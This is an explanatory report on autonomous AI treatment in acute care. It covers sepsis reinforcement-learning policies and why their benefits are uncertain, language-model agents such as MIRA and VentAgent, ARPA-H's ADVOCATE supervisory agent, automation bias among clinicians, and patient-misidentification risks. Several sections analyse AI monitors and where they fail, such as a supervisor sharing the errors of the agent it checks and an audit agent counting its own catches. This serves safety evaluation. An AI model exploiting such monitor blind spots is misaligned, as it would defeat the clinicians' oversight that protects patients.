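value of an action = reward this hour + γ × value of the best action next hour

The software starts with guesses, then goes through the records repeatedly and adjusts the values until the two sides roughly agree. This spreads credit for survival back from the last hour to the decisions that led to it. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99 with one-hour steps, a reward keeps 79% of its weight after a day and 30% after five days. The finished policy picks the action with the highest value in each state.

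The best-known early example is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes it as a proof of concept for sepsis, where doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, patients whose actual doses came closest to its recommendations had the best survival.

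A worthless program could produce the same pattern. If it recommended one small dose of vasopressor for everybody, survival would still be best among patients whose actual dose matched the recommendation. This is because mildly ill patients mostly receive small doses and mostly survive, while the sickest receive large doses and many of them die. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) says that learned sepsis policies face a "severe evaluation challenge", and later researchers have had to design their comparisons more carefully.

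### The vasopressin study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addresses only one treatment decision, when to start vasopressin. Doctors usually treat septic shock, the severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure collapses, with norepinephrine first, which narrows the blood vessels. If that isn't enough, they may add vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows them. No randomized trial has established the best time to add it.

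The researchers trained their policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, dividing each patient's record into as many as 120 one-hour steps. The policy's inputs included 14 measurements that change over time, such as vital signs and blood results, and its only choice was whether to start vasopressin. The reward was a weighted mix of survival, mean arterial pressure, norepinephrine dose, lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when the circulation is failing) and an organ failure score. They then compared the policy with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

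| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate at that point (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

When a patient's treatment matched the policy, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower. If the treatment caused all of that difference, a 40% risk of death would fall to about 35%. The odds of needing a kidney machine were about half as high, while the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

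The study also supports the claim that fixed rules miss something. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three simple rules: start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, or when MAP is still below 65 mmHg more than 12 hours after shock began. Treatment that matched any of these rules was associated with a higher risk of death than the doctors' usual practice. All three are weak comparisons because they delay vasopressin until the patient is very ill. But starting vasopressin two hours into shock for every patient had no clear link with mortality, so early treatment alone probably doesn't explain the learned policy's result.

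### Why the estimated benefit may be wrong

Nobody has used this policy to treat patients. The estimate comes from patients whose doctors happened to make the choices it recommends, and those patients may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Researchers call this problem confounding. Suppose vasopressin has no effect, and 10% of 100 mildly ill patients and 50% of 100 severely ill patients die. Doctors give the drug to 20 of the mildly ill and 80 of the severely ill. As a result, 42 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated patients, so the drug appears to more than double mortality. A policy trained on these records without information on severity would learn to avoid the drug.

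Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for the recorded severity of illness, but the records did not include the source of each infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. They calculated that an unmeasured variable could explain away the whole result if it was associated with both the treatment match and survival by a factor of about 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the benefit statistically uncertain. An association that strong is plausible. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of a vigilant team, and such a team probably does other things early too. When they also adjusted for features of the hospital and ward in their largest outside dataset, from Pennsylvania, the odds of death were 13% lower with a match, but the margin of error just included no benefit.

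Records also contain few patients who received what the policy recommends. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the policy also recommended it, but only 14% of them received it in the recommended hour. One method the researchers used, weighted importance sampling, estimates a policy's reward by giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. Such patients quickly become rarer as records get longer. If doctor and policy had a 90% chance of agreeing in each hour, only 8% of patients would match for a full day, and about three in a million for five days. The estimate can then depend on a handful of people. In the 628 California patients set aside for testing, the policy's estimated advantage was 15 points of reward, with a margin of error from −48 to 129.

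The data also can't determine which reward to use. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so the patient needs less norepinephrine. A reward that favors a lower norepinephrine dose will favor vasopressin, even if the patient is no better off. The organ failure score has a similar bias because it counts norepinephrine too. When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted every part of the reward equally, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they used two-hour steps, or when they lowered the discount factor γ to 0.95, which reduces the weight of a death five days away to 0.2% of its full value.

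The policy may still well be better than current practice, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials to find out. But their study included more than 14,000 patients and produced only an uncertain answer about when to start one drug. It did not cover the dose or when to stop. An agent treating a collapse would make many such decisions within minutes.

### Agents built on language models

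Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, are another way to choose a treatment. They already contain much of what medical textbooks and guidelines recommend, so they don't have to learn it from hospital records.

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent called MIRA on 574 emergency department cases from a Boston hospital. MIRA worked in a simulated hospital record system. It questioned a patient played by a second AI system, ordered tests, made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs and scheduled operations, choosing from more than 85,000 options.

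On 311 of the cases, MIRA made the correct diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians using the same simulation. A second group, mostly junior doctors, scored 71.1%. The physicians may do better on a real ward. In the simulation they requested only 28% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, while MIRA requested 51%.

Correct prescriptions matter more when treatment is automatic. A physician reviewed 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions or allergy conflicts, but 11 prescriptions had the wrong dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. The software could only select options that exist in the record system, so it could not invent a route, but it could still choose an unsuitable one. In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse would probably catch many of these errors,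 but they would not have the chance if the agent controlled the pump directly.

The eight diagnoses in the test did not include cardiac arrest or septic shock. The closest was pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. MIRA scored lowest on pneumonia (72%) and urinary infections (78%), two common causes of sepsis. The researchers also removed cases whose records lacked information needed for the diagnosis, although missing information is normal when someone collapses. MIRA runs on an outdated model, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, so newer software might score higher. Ferber and colleagues want treatment recommendations to still require a physician's approval.

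*VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to emergency treatment, with a system that adjusts a ventilator. The patients have acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and pass too little oxygen into the blood. Every 30 minutes, a language model summarizes the patient's condition and the limits that apply. One agent then proposes changes to improve oxygen levels and another to remove carbon dioxide, each in a conservative, a standard and an aggressive version. Three more agents review the nine combinations for the risk of lung injury, low oxygen and acidic blood, and a coordinator decides.

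Hao and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because reinforcement learning usually combines every goal into one score, so the software can accept a dangerous lung pressure to improve oxygen levels. In VentAgent, the coordinator is supposed to treat the pressure limit as absolute. The written reasoning also lets a doctor see which agent objected to what, though it may not reflect how the decision was actually made.

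The tests used 100 virtual patients in a physiology simulator, each for a simulated day. In severe cases, the rate of dangerously acidic blood was 8% with VentAgent, compared with 28% and 37% with two simpler ways of prompting a language model. The main results compare VentAgent only with other language-model methods, so they don't show whether it beats an ordinary ventilator controller or a doctor. Hao and colleagues require a human in the loop and physical safeguards, such as pressure valves, that override the software's commands.

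### ADVOCATE and its supervisory agent

ARPA-H's ADVOCATE program is the largest current attempt to put a treating agent and a supervisory agent into ordinary care. The four-year program has a total budget of $62.7 million, and ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, are each building an agent for patients. Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their clinics and hospitals.

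Stanford University is building the supervisory agent, which will watch the other agents for unsafe recommendations and unfamiliar behavior once they are in use. It filters for unusual outputs, screens them against rules, and then has an auditing agent research the case in depth, with each stage needing more computing power than the last. It gives a reason for each claim it checks so that people can inspect its work. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the whole program.

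ADVOCATE concerns heart failure care between visits, not emergencies. Its agents may write and change prescriptions, according to ARPA-H, and must recommend when a human should step in. If an agent raises a tablet's dose too far, a supervisor or nurse may have hours or days to notice. A wrong dose of norepinephrine can do harm within a minute or two, and Stanford's in-depth audit may take longer. Success in ADVOCATE would show that supervised agents can manage a chronic illness, but would be weak evidence for letting them treat a collapse.

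### Whether one AI can check another

The main objection to a supervisory agent is that it may make the same errors as the agent it supervises. Two language models trained on similar text can be wrong about a drug in the same way, and the supervisor will then approve the mistake.

Suppose a clinical agent makes a harmful choice in 1 case out of 100, and its supervisor caught 90% of harmful choices in testing. If the supervisor does equally well on the agent's real mistakes, a harmful choice gets through in 1 case out of 1,000. If it catches only 40% of them because the two systems tend to make the same errors, the figure is 6 in 1,000. Developers therefore need to test a supervisor on mistakes the clinical agent actually made, because errors planted for the test may be easier to spot.

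VentAgent shows how hard it is to measure whether one AI agent catches another's errors. It has an audit agent that checks each stage and can order a correction. In severe cases, the audit agent intervened on 11.5% of the treatment proposals, mostly for faulty logic, and Hao and colleagues report a recovery rate of 94%. But the audit agent did the counting, so an error it failed to recognize would not appear in either figure. According to the paper, VentAgent's agents are all the same language model with different instructions, which makes shared errors more likely.

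Supporters can reply that a supervisor doesn't have to be another language model. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) describe "propose-then-certify", in which a learning system proposes an action and separate software checks it against hard constraints and risk limits. If the proposal fails, the checker can change it to the nearest permitted action or switch to a more cautious policy. Dai and colleagues also want the checker to log every correction, because repeated corrections are a warning that the learning system has met conditions it can't handle.

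Two of the ADVOCATE teams have adopted part of this idea. Updoc separates the conversation with the patient from the authority to act, and a rules system written by clinicians must validate every action before it happens. Stanford's second stage also uses rules. A rules-based checker can't share a language model's error about the maximum dose of norepinephrine, because a person entered the maximum.

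## The case for leaving the decision with a clinician

People who want a clinician to keep the decision say that the first question is whether the patient needs norepinephrine at all, and that the answer often depends on things no device measures. A maximum dose limits how much the patient can receive, but it doesn't answer that question.

### What a clinician adds

In the invented case, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure fell together. The same thing happens in an ordinary faint, which can look much like a failing heart on the monitor. A needle or the sight of blood can set off a faint. Nerves slow the heart and relax the blood vessels, and both usually recover within a minute or two once the patient lies flat. A nurse who had just drawn blood would suspect a faint and raise the patient's legs.

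A clinician can notice a blood-soaked dressing, feel that the patient's hands are cold, or ask where it hurts. Extra sensors could give an AI some of this information, but only about the signs that engineers had thought of.

A clinician can decide that a blood pressure target is wrong for a particular patient, whereas a pressure controller has to bring mean arterial pressure to the target regardless. Someone whose pressure is always low may be awake, warm and passing urine at 58 mmHg, and may need no treatment. *Hypotension in ICU Patients Receiving Vasopressor Therapy* reports that in one hospital, 92% of 354 spells of low pressure ended without any recorded increase in vasopressor dose. A controller would probably have raised the dose in most of them. It is unclear from the records whether staff judged that the pressure would recover or hadn't noticed that it was low. The few spells that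 ended around the time of a dose increase were shorter, which is some evidence in favor of controllers.

The patient's wishes also matter. Some are in the record, such as an order not to resuscitate, but people change their minds, and a patient who is still conscious can tell a nurse that they don't want to be paced.

Colleagues can also ask a clinician for reasons before the treatment starts. If the clinician says "I think she's bleeding," everyone in the room knows to look for blood, and someone who knows better can object. But human reasons aren't always reliable. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, point out that the explanations doctors give afterward can be as opaque as an AI system's.

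### Whether a clinician can respond in time

Leaving the decision with a clinician depends on one being there soon enough. The figure of more than two minutes from Felippe and colleagues is for ordinary care, in which someone has to notice the low pressure and then treat it, so it doesn't measure how fast staff would answer an AI system's request for approval. A loud alarm might bring them sooner, but they would then have to read the proposal and check it against the patient.

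At the rate in the Amsterdam registry, a patient in ventricular fibrillation would lose about 12% of their remaining chance of survival during a two-minute wait for approval. There is no comparable figure for low blood pressure.

Staff also need time to take over when a device that has been working alone detects a fault and enters its fallback mode, the state in which automatic control stops. This can happen fairly often. Felippe and colleagues describe an early phenylephrine controller that had to be interrupted in 7 of 60 women, mostly because shivering spoiled the blood pressure cuff readings.

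Newer equipment has done better. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a study of 12 operations, the anesthesia provider never had to override the controller during a median of four hours. But with only 12 operations, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no overrides even if one operation in five needed one. The provider was also present throughout, unlike the nurses in the invented case.

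Neither result shows how long a takeover lasts. Felippe and colleagues complain that studies often describe takeover times and alarm handling without measuring them. The pooled analysis by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues covers blood pressure control, drug doses and adverse events, but not overrides.

### How automation weakens the person in charge

Even a clinician who is present may not supervise the machine well. The FDA guidance warns that automation can move staff from an active role to a passive one and defines four hazards that can result.

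Automation bias is the tendency to believe automated information without checking it. A ready-made answer makes the effort of checking seem unnecessary. Suppose an AI system recommends doubling the norepinephrine for septic shock. A tired doctor who sees the low blood pressure and the fever may approve the dose without lifting the blanket and finding that the patient is bleeding. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The review also describes a simulated study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without advice.

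Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were reading images without the patient present, so they could not observe signs in the patient that might contradict a suggestion.

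Complacency makes people check the machine less often. A nurse who has watched a pump work correctly for months learns that checking it turns up nothing, so she gives her attention to other patients. If she looks once an hour instead of every 15 minutes, a disconnected line can go unnoticed for most of an hour. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* adds that overload and fatigue make the problem worse. Both are common on night shifts. More reliable machines may also make people more complacent, because dangerous proposals become rare. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and a nurse approves ten per shift, she will see a dangerous one about every 100 shifts.

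Loss of situational awareness means that staff no longer know the state of the patient or the device. A nurse who adjusts a drug by hand can tell that the patient is getting worse when each increase works less well than the last. A controller can hold mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg all night while the patient slowly bleeds and the norepinephrine dose quadruples, so the pressure on the monitor still looks fine. If the controller then enters its fallback mode, the nurse takes over a patient who is much sicker than she thought.

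Clinicians also lose track of patients when no automation is involved. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, found situation awareness errors in 81.5% of the incident reports they reviewed. People report incidents because something went wrong, so this isn't the error rate of ordinary care, but it does show that manual treatment doesn't guarantee awareness.

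Loss of skill is a slower risk. Nurses get practice each time they adjust norepinephrine by hand. A nurse who trains on a ward where controllers do this work may first have to do it when the network fails. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in this kind of care. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises a similar concern about trainees' diagnostic reasoning, but relies largely on opinion papers and surveys.

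Supporters of automation reply that it can also improve human judgment. *Fully automated life support* argues that a machine that handles routine adjustments gives caregivers more time to think about treatment targets and the patient's overall condition. That is true if they spend the time on the patient, but on a short-staffed ward, the hospital may instead give each nurse more patients.

### The simulation with 38 intensivists

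Festor and colleagues tested whether doctors would reject dangerous treatment advice from an AI system. They set up a mock intensive care room in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care physicians saw six simulated patients with sepsis.

The physician first examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the physician chose the doses again and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. The researchers had invented all six recommendations. Four were safe and two were dangerous, such as a large vasopressor increase for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

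The physicians stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations, so about 13 of 76 would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones. Asking is sensible, but the senior doctor may be at home at night.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Not all of these stops were mistakes, because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. But if the recommendations had been right, each stop would have delayed a useful treatment.

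Each physician faced two dangerous scenarios, and in one of them the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous treatment to allowing it.

The researchers also tracked the physicians' eyes with glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. Physicians averaged 960 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI screen after a dangerous recommendation and 700 after a safe one. They did not look more at the monitor, the chart or the patient in response to dangerous advice. They may have felt no need to, since they had just examined the patient, but there was no visible sign that anyone investigated why the advice was wrong.

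The AI's explanations didn't seem to help either. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation. The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

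*Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiment's main results in October 2023, before the experiment was formally published, but its age matters little here because no real AI was involved. The setting matters more, because the physicians had no time pressure. Nagendran and colleagues give an average of 5.4 minutes per scenario. The dangerous doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. Each physician chose a dose before seeing the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with. A ward system that shows its proposal first would remove that protection, so 83% is probably optimistic for an emergency.

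### Four ways to arrange oversight

A hospital can place the human decision before the treatment, during a short pause, hours earlier or afterward.

| Arrangement | Delay it adds | What it can prevent | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each act | The clinician's whole response time | A wrong treatment, if the clinician checks the patient | Too slow for cardiac arrest unless staff are at the bedside | Decisions that can wait several minutes or hours |
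| Short veto window | The length of the window | Errors that someone nearby spots at once | Treatment goes ahead if nobody is watching | Decisions within minutes, with staff present |
| Limits approved in advance | None | Treatment outside the limits | Situations that nobody foresaw | Decisions within seconds |
| Review afterward | None | A repeat of the same error | Too late to stop the act itself | Slow trends over hours, and as a backup |

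The veto window is a poor compromise on an unattended ward. Suppose a nurse reaches the screen within two minutes half the time, and then catches 83% of dangerous actions. A two-minute window would stop about 42% of dangerous actions, while delaying every correct treatment by two minutes. A 30-second window would stop far fewer.

The machine could start some treatments before a clinician arrives. Norepinephrine, for example, wears off within minutes, so in most patients a nurse who arrives after a small dose has started can still stop it before it does much harm. A shock cannot be undone once the machine has delivered it.

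Approving limits in advance keeps more human judgment than it may seem to, because the doctor can think without an alarm sounding, examine the patient and ask what treatment the patient would accept. In the invented case, a doctor might have let pacing start automatically that night but required a nurse to confirm the first dose of norepinephrine. That approval would need an expiry time, because a limit that suits the patient at 8 p.m. may be wrong by 3 a.m.

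Hospitals can also let a computer make some changes alone and require a clinician's approval for others. Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, tested such a system in a randomized trial of 39 patients. Their computer used fuzzy logic, which treats "low" and "falling" as matters of degree, and could change the norepinephrine rate by up to 20% every seven minutes on its own. If the rate was above 1 mg an hour and the computer calculated a second 20% change in a row, an alarm sounded and a clinician had to assess the patient and approve or refuse the change. Staff could also take over at any time.

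Patients on the controller needed norepinephrine for a median of 28.5 hours, compared with 57.5 hours for those whose doctors adjusted it. Seven patients died in each group. The unit had no protocol for nurses to reduce the drug, so the difference might have been smaller in a unit that reduced it faster. The trial shows that automatic small dose changes and human approval of large ones can work together in very sick patients. Merouani and colleagues don't report how often clinicians refused a change, so it is unclear whether the approval step protected anyone.

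### What would settle the dispute

Two rates matter most: how often a supervisor stops a dangerous action in time, and how often the same supervisor stops a correct one. Approval prevents more harm than it causes if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × D

where p is the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, c is the share of those that the clinician stops in time, and H is the harm one of them would do. On the other side, f is the share of correct actions that the clinician stops, and D is the harm from losing or delaying one. The formula leaves out the delay to the correct actions that the clinician approves, so it slightly flatters human approval.

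With the rates from the simulation and one dangerous action in 100, the left side is 0.0083 × H and the right side is 0.287 × D. Approval is then worthwhile only if a dangerous action does about 35 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a correct one. That is almost impossible for a shock during fibrillation, because losing a correct shock can kill the patient, but easy for a small norepinephrine adjustment, where the patient may lose only a few minutes at a slightly better blood pressure. Much of the disagreement about human command may come from people picturing different treatments.

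The rates need better measurement. A useful trial would randomly assign teams on a simulated night ward to the four arrangements, give each nurse several patients, and include both subtle and extreme dangerous actions. It would record when the supervisor noticed, when they acted, and whether the dangerous action had already done harm. Staff responses can also be timed with real patients. The trial in *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* recorded how long anesthesiologists in its control group took to start treatment after MAP fell below 65 mmHg. FDA also recommends that clinical studies collect data on how users respond to faults and fallback modes.

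Dangerous actions would have to be rare in such a trial. A third of the recommendations in the London simulation were dangerous, which may have kept the physicians alert. If one action in 100 were dangerous, the researchers would need 7,600 proposals to include as many dangerous ones as the simulation did with 228.

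## Whether the system is treating the right patient

An autonomous system can read a heart rhythm correctly, choose the right drug and still harm someone if the rhythm comes from one patient and the drug goes into another. This is misassociation, the linking of a device, signal or record to the wrong patient. Better signal processing doesn't prevent it. If every sensor is on the patient in the next bed, the signals will agree with each other and pass software checks that the trace has the shape of a heartbeat, that it is free of artifacts and that a pulse in the artery follows each electrical beat.

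When readings stop and then resume, a device also generally can't detect whether they now come from a different patient, according to *Point-of-Care Identity Management (PCIM)* (2017), a white paper from IHE, a group that develops standards for hospital equipment. A clinician has to tell the device that the patient has changed.

### How the links break

A wristband links the patient to a medical record, and sensors link the patient to a monitor. Entries in the hospital's software link the monitor and the drug pump to the record, sometimes by way of the bed. A system that controls the pump needs all of these links to be correct when it acts.

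| Link | How it can break | What an automatic system might then do |
|---|---|---|
| Body to record | A clerk registers the patient under someone else's record | Miss an allergy or a refusal of treatment |
| Body to sensor | Two patients' portable heart monitors get swapped | Treat one patient for the other's rhythm |
| Monitor to record | Staff don't unlink the monitor when a patient leaves | Act on the next patient's readings under the old name |
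| Bed to patient | The software registers a bed move too early or too late | Treat whoever is in the bed |
| Pump to record | A nurse moves a pump to another room | Start a drug in the wrong person |

Portable monitors can lead to patient mix-ups. Many ward patients wear a telemetry pack, a small wireless transmitter connected to electrodes on the chest. NHS England's *Variation in use of cardiac telemetry* notes that the rhythm may appear only at a central nurses' station, and the patient may be out of sight. Someone watching that screen can't see who is wearing the pack. According to *Keeping Watch* (2025), a newsletter from Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, recent incident reports still include mismatches between patients' pack numbers and the central monitors.

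Fixed monitors can mix up patients when one leaves and another arrives. A flyer for nurses in Maine, Northern Light Health's *BMDI Inland Birthing Center Flyer*, warns that unless staff unlink the monitor, the new patient's vital signs can go into the previous patient's record. This step is easy to forget because, as IHE observes, disconnecting a patient is less noticeable than connecting one. Even when staff remember, they may do it in the wrong place. An old Philips monitor manual cautions that if they discharge the last patient only at the bedside, the central station can overwrite the new patient's name with the old one. An Ontario hospital's instructions, Niagara Health's *BMDI Inpatient Nursing Device Association Disassociation* (2024), describe linking errors as "very common" and tell nurses to take as much care over the step as over giving a drug.

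Hospitals handle bed moves in two ways, and each has a weakness. According to Western Health's *Device Association and Disassociation* (2023), a patient's chart at an Australian hospital network stays linked to a device until staff unlink it, even if the patient moves. The chart of a patient who has changed beds could therefore still receive readings from the old bed. Other hospitals link the monitor to whoever the admission system lists in that bed, but IHE warns that the list may change before the patient arrives or some time after. Drug pumps move around more than monitors and often send their data through a separate system, so their links have to be maintained separately.

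The record itself can also be wrong. Green and Adelman discuss a man who saw results online for a blood test he had never had. A clinic had checked in a new patient under his name. He noticed the error himself, which an unconscious patient can't do.

### A man taken for the patient in the next bed

*Access to critical patient information at the bedside*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes the case of a 79-year-old man on a hospital ward. At around two in the afternoon, physiotherapists found him unresponsive, cold and blue-lipped, with a weak pulse, and alerted a healthcare assistant. The man's nurse was on a break, so the assistant fetched another nurse, who was on her first day on the ward and was looking after the women on the other side.

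The staff at the bedside identified the man from a printed handover sheet and saw "DNACPR" (do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation) beside the name. When his heart then stopped, they made him comfortable and did not start CPR. His own nurse came to the bed after hearing that he had died and realized that her colleagues had mistaken him for the man in the next bed, who had the same first name and a DNACPR order. The patient who died was supposed to receive CPR.

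She pulled the emergency alarm and the resuscitation team treated him, but he died. HSIB's summary puts the delay at around 10 minutes, and its detailed timeline at 5 to 10.

Several sources of information could have revealed the mistake.

- The man's wristband had his full name and date of birth, but nobody read it. It was an emergency, and each person trusted that the others had already identified him.
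- The handover sheet was correct, but the staff read the entry for the wrong man. The nurse had no sheet of her own for the male patients and used the assistant's copy, which did not highlight similar names.
- The electronic record would have shown the right instruction, but the ward had only three or four computers for 18 beds, and the staff recalled having no access to one at the bedside. The nurse's password for the handheld devices wasn't working that morning, and those devices didn't show resuscitation orders anyway. The record system could flag patients who shared a last name, but these two shared only a first name.
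- The whiteboard by the bed was probably outside the nurse's line of sight. Staff recalled that the boards showed only first names at the time, so it would have been little help.
- The signed forms were in an office in the middle of the ward.

Prompt CPR might not have saved him. HSIB cites an audit in which 22.7% of people who had a cardiac arrest in hospital survived to go home, and his chance may have been lower because he was already cold and blue. But because of the mistake, he went several minutes without CPR when it might have helped.

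A connected AI system could have avoided this error or repeated it. If a nurse had scanned the man's wristband when connecting him to a monitor, the system would have found the right record without a free computer or a working password. If the monitor had been linked to his neighbor's record, the system would have found a genuine order against CPR and followed it. Checking the order's accuracy would not have helped, because it was correct for the neighbor. The error was discovered because a nurse recognized the man, which a system connected only to monitors and records can't do.

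ECRI Institute (2016), a US nonprofit that studies patient safety, also received a report of a team that did not resuscitate a patient because it mistakenly followed another patient's do-not-resuscitate order.

### How one swap harms two people

Only one patient was harmed in the English case, because the neighbor needed no treatment at that moment. Swapping two patients' monitors can endanger both. ECRI Institute's *New Patient Safety E-lert, available now for free, addresses reported problems* (2011) describes many reports of staff monitoring the wrong patients' hearts while unmonitored patients died after dangerous rhythms. It gives no count and says the extent of harm from misidentification is unknown.

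Those deaths happened because nobody treated the patient in trouble. Automatic treatment can also harm a second patient, by treating someone who doesn't need it. Suppose Ann's monitor is linked to Ben's record and Ben's monitor to Ann's, and both patients have a norepinephrine pump on standby. Ben's mean arterial pressure falls to 45 mmHg while Ann's is a healthy 85. The system records the 45 under Ann's name and starts her pump. Her pressure rises, but the controller is receiving Ben's readings, which stay at 45. It calculates that the dose is too low and keeps raising it until the pump reaches its maximum.

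The readings under Ben's name are Ann's, so Ben gets no treatment and no low-pressure alarm sounds for him. As Ann's pressure rises to 130, the system records a dangerously high pressure for Ben. If it can also give drugs that lower blood pressure, it may give him one.

This is worse than an ordinary dosing error because the readings don't respond to the drug, so the error grows. A maximum dose helps Ann but does nothing for Ben. A better safeguard would be for the system to stop and call a nurse if two or three dose increases have no visible effect, although a correctly linked patient who is bleeding can also show no response.

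### What the error reports show

*Health Information Technology–Related Wrong-Patient Errors* (Kim, Howe and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 1,189 reports of patient mix-ups involving health software. About 24% of the errors, or 290, reached the patient. Of these, 110 involved an inappropriate drug and 65 the wrong test or procedure. Across all the reports, errors most often began during ordering or prescribing, which accounted for 498.

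Automation would prevent some of these errors, such as a tired doctor clicking on the wrong name in a list, because software connected to one bed doesn't choose from a list. But it would also remove a check. Nurses, technicians and other staff caught 60.5% of the errors that were stopped before they reached the patient, and they would have no such chance with an agent that controls the pump directly.

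ECRI Institute collected a larger set of 7,613 wrong-patient events at 181 organizations between January 2013 and August 2015. About 13% of the errors arose at registration, for example when staff created a second record for the same person or merged two people's records into one. Of the events with a harm score, 91% were caught before they harmed anyone. HealthExec's *Patient ID errors happen* reports that of the 1,752 errors assessed for harm, two led to a death and 149 needed some intervention and may have caused permanent damage.

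Neither dataset gives a rate of misidentification. Organizations reported to ECRI voluntarily, nobody counted the correct identifications, and unnoticed errors went unreported. *Positive patient identification* (2024), by HSIB's successor HSSIB, found 171 serious misidentification incidents in an English database covering almost six years and concluded that health services underestimate the risk. Staff may also record a misidentification as another kind of error, such as a medication error.

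Most of these reports are about the wrong chart, specimen or order, and only some concern monitors and pumps. *Alarm Interventions during Medical Telemetry Monitoring* (2008) is more relevant because it covers 277 reports and three deaths related to telemetry alarms in Pennsylvania. Its analysts listed patient misidentification among the high-priority ways the process could fail, but didn't state in their summary how many of the reports involved it.

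### Treatments that depend on the right record

For some decisions, the system needs to know who the patient is as well as how their heart is beating. Some norepinephrine solutions contain a sulfite preservative that can cause a severe reaction in sensitive people. A doctor might still use such a solution to save a life, but would want to know about the sensitivity.

Implanted devices can change what a reading means. Some people with severe heart failure have an implanted pump that moves blood steadily, so they may have no pulse that can be felt, even when they are sitting up and talking. A system using another patient's record could mistake the missing pulse for cardiac arrest.

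Refusals of treatment are harder for software to apply. HSIB explains that in England a DNACPR form guides staff but isn't legally binding, whereas a valid advance decision to refuse treatment is. A DNACPR form also covers only cardiac arrest. A patient who has one may still want pacing for a slow heartbeat or norepinephrine for low blood pressure, and a program that treats the form as a refusal of all emergency care could withhold these treatments.

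The right patient's record can also contain the wrong instruction. HSIB found wards where the handover sheet and the electronic record disagreed, and staff told investigators that the electronic DNACPR note was sometimes entered without a signed form. In some hospitals, a blank field meant that the patient should receive CPR. Software can't tell whether a field was left blank for that reason or hasn't been filled in yet.

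One argument for AI agents over fixed rules is that they can use the blood results and history in a patient's record. The risk of a link to the wrong record weakens this argument, because the more an agent relies on the record, the more ways a wrong link can mislead it. For example, an agent that reads a neighboring patient's high potassium may give calcium to a patient who doesn't need it, whereas a simple pacing rule doesn't use potassium.

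### Safeguards

#### Scanning and radio tags

A nurse can link the monitor and the pump to the patient by scanning barcodes on both devices and the patient's wristband. IHE's *Point-of-Care Identity Management (PCIM)* (2026), a standard published for trial use in May, treats a barcode as strong evidence of identity and a name or location as weak evidence. It also requires the software that manages the links to check for conflicts, such as a single-patient device already linked to someone else.

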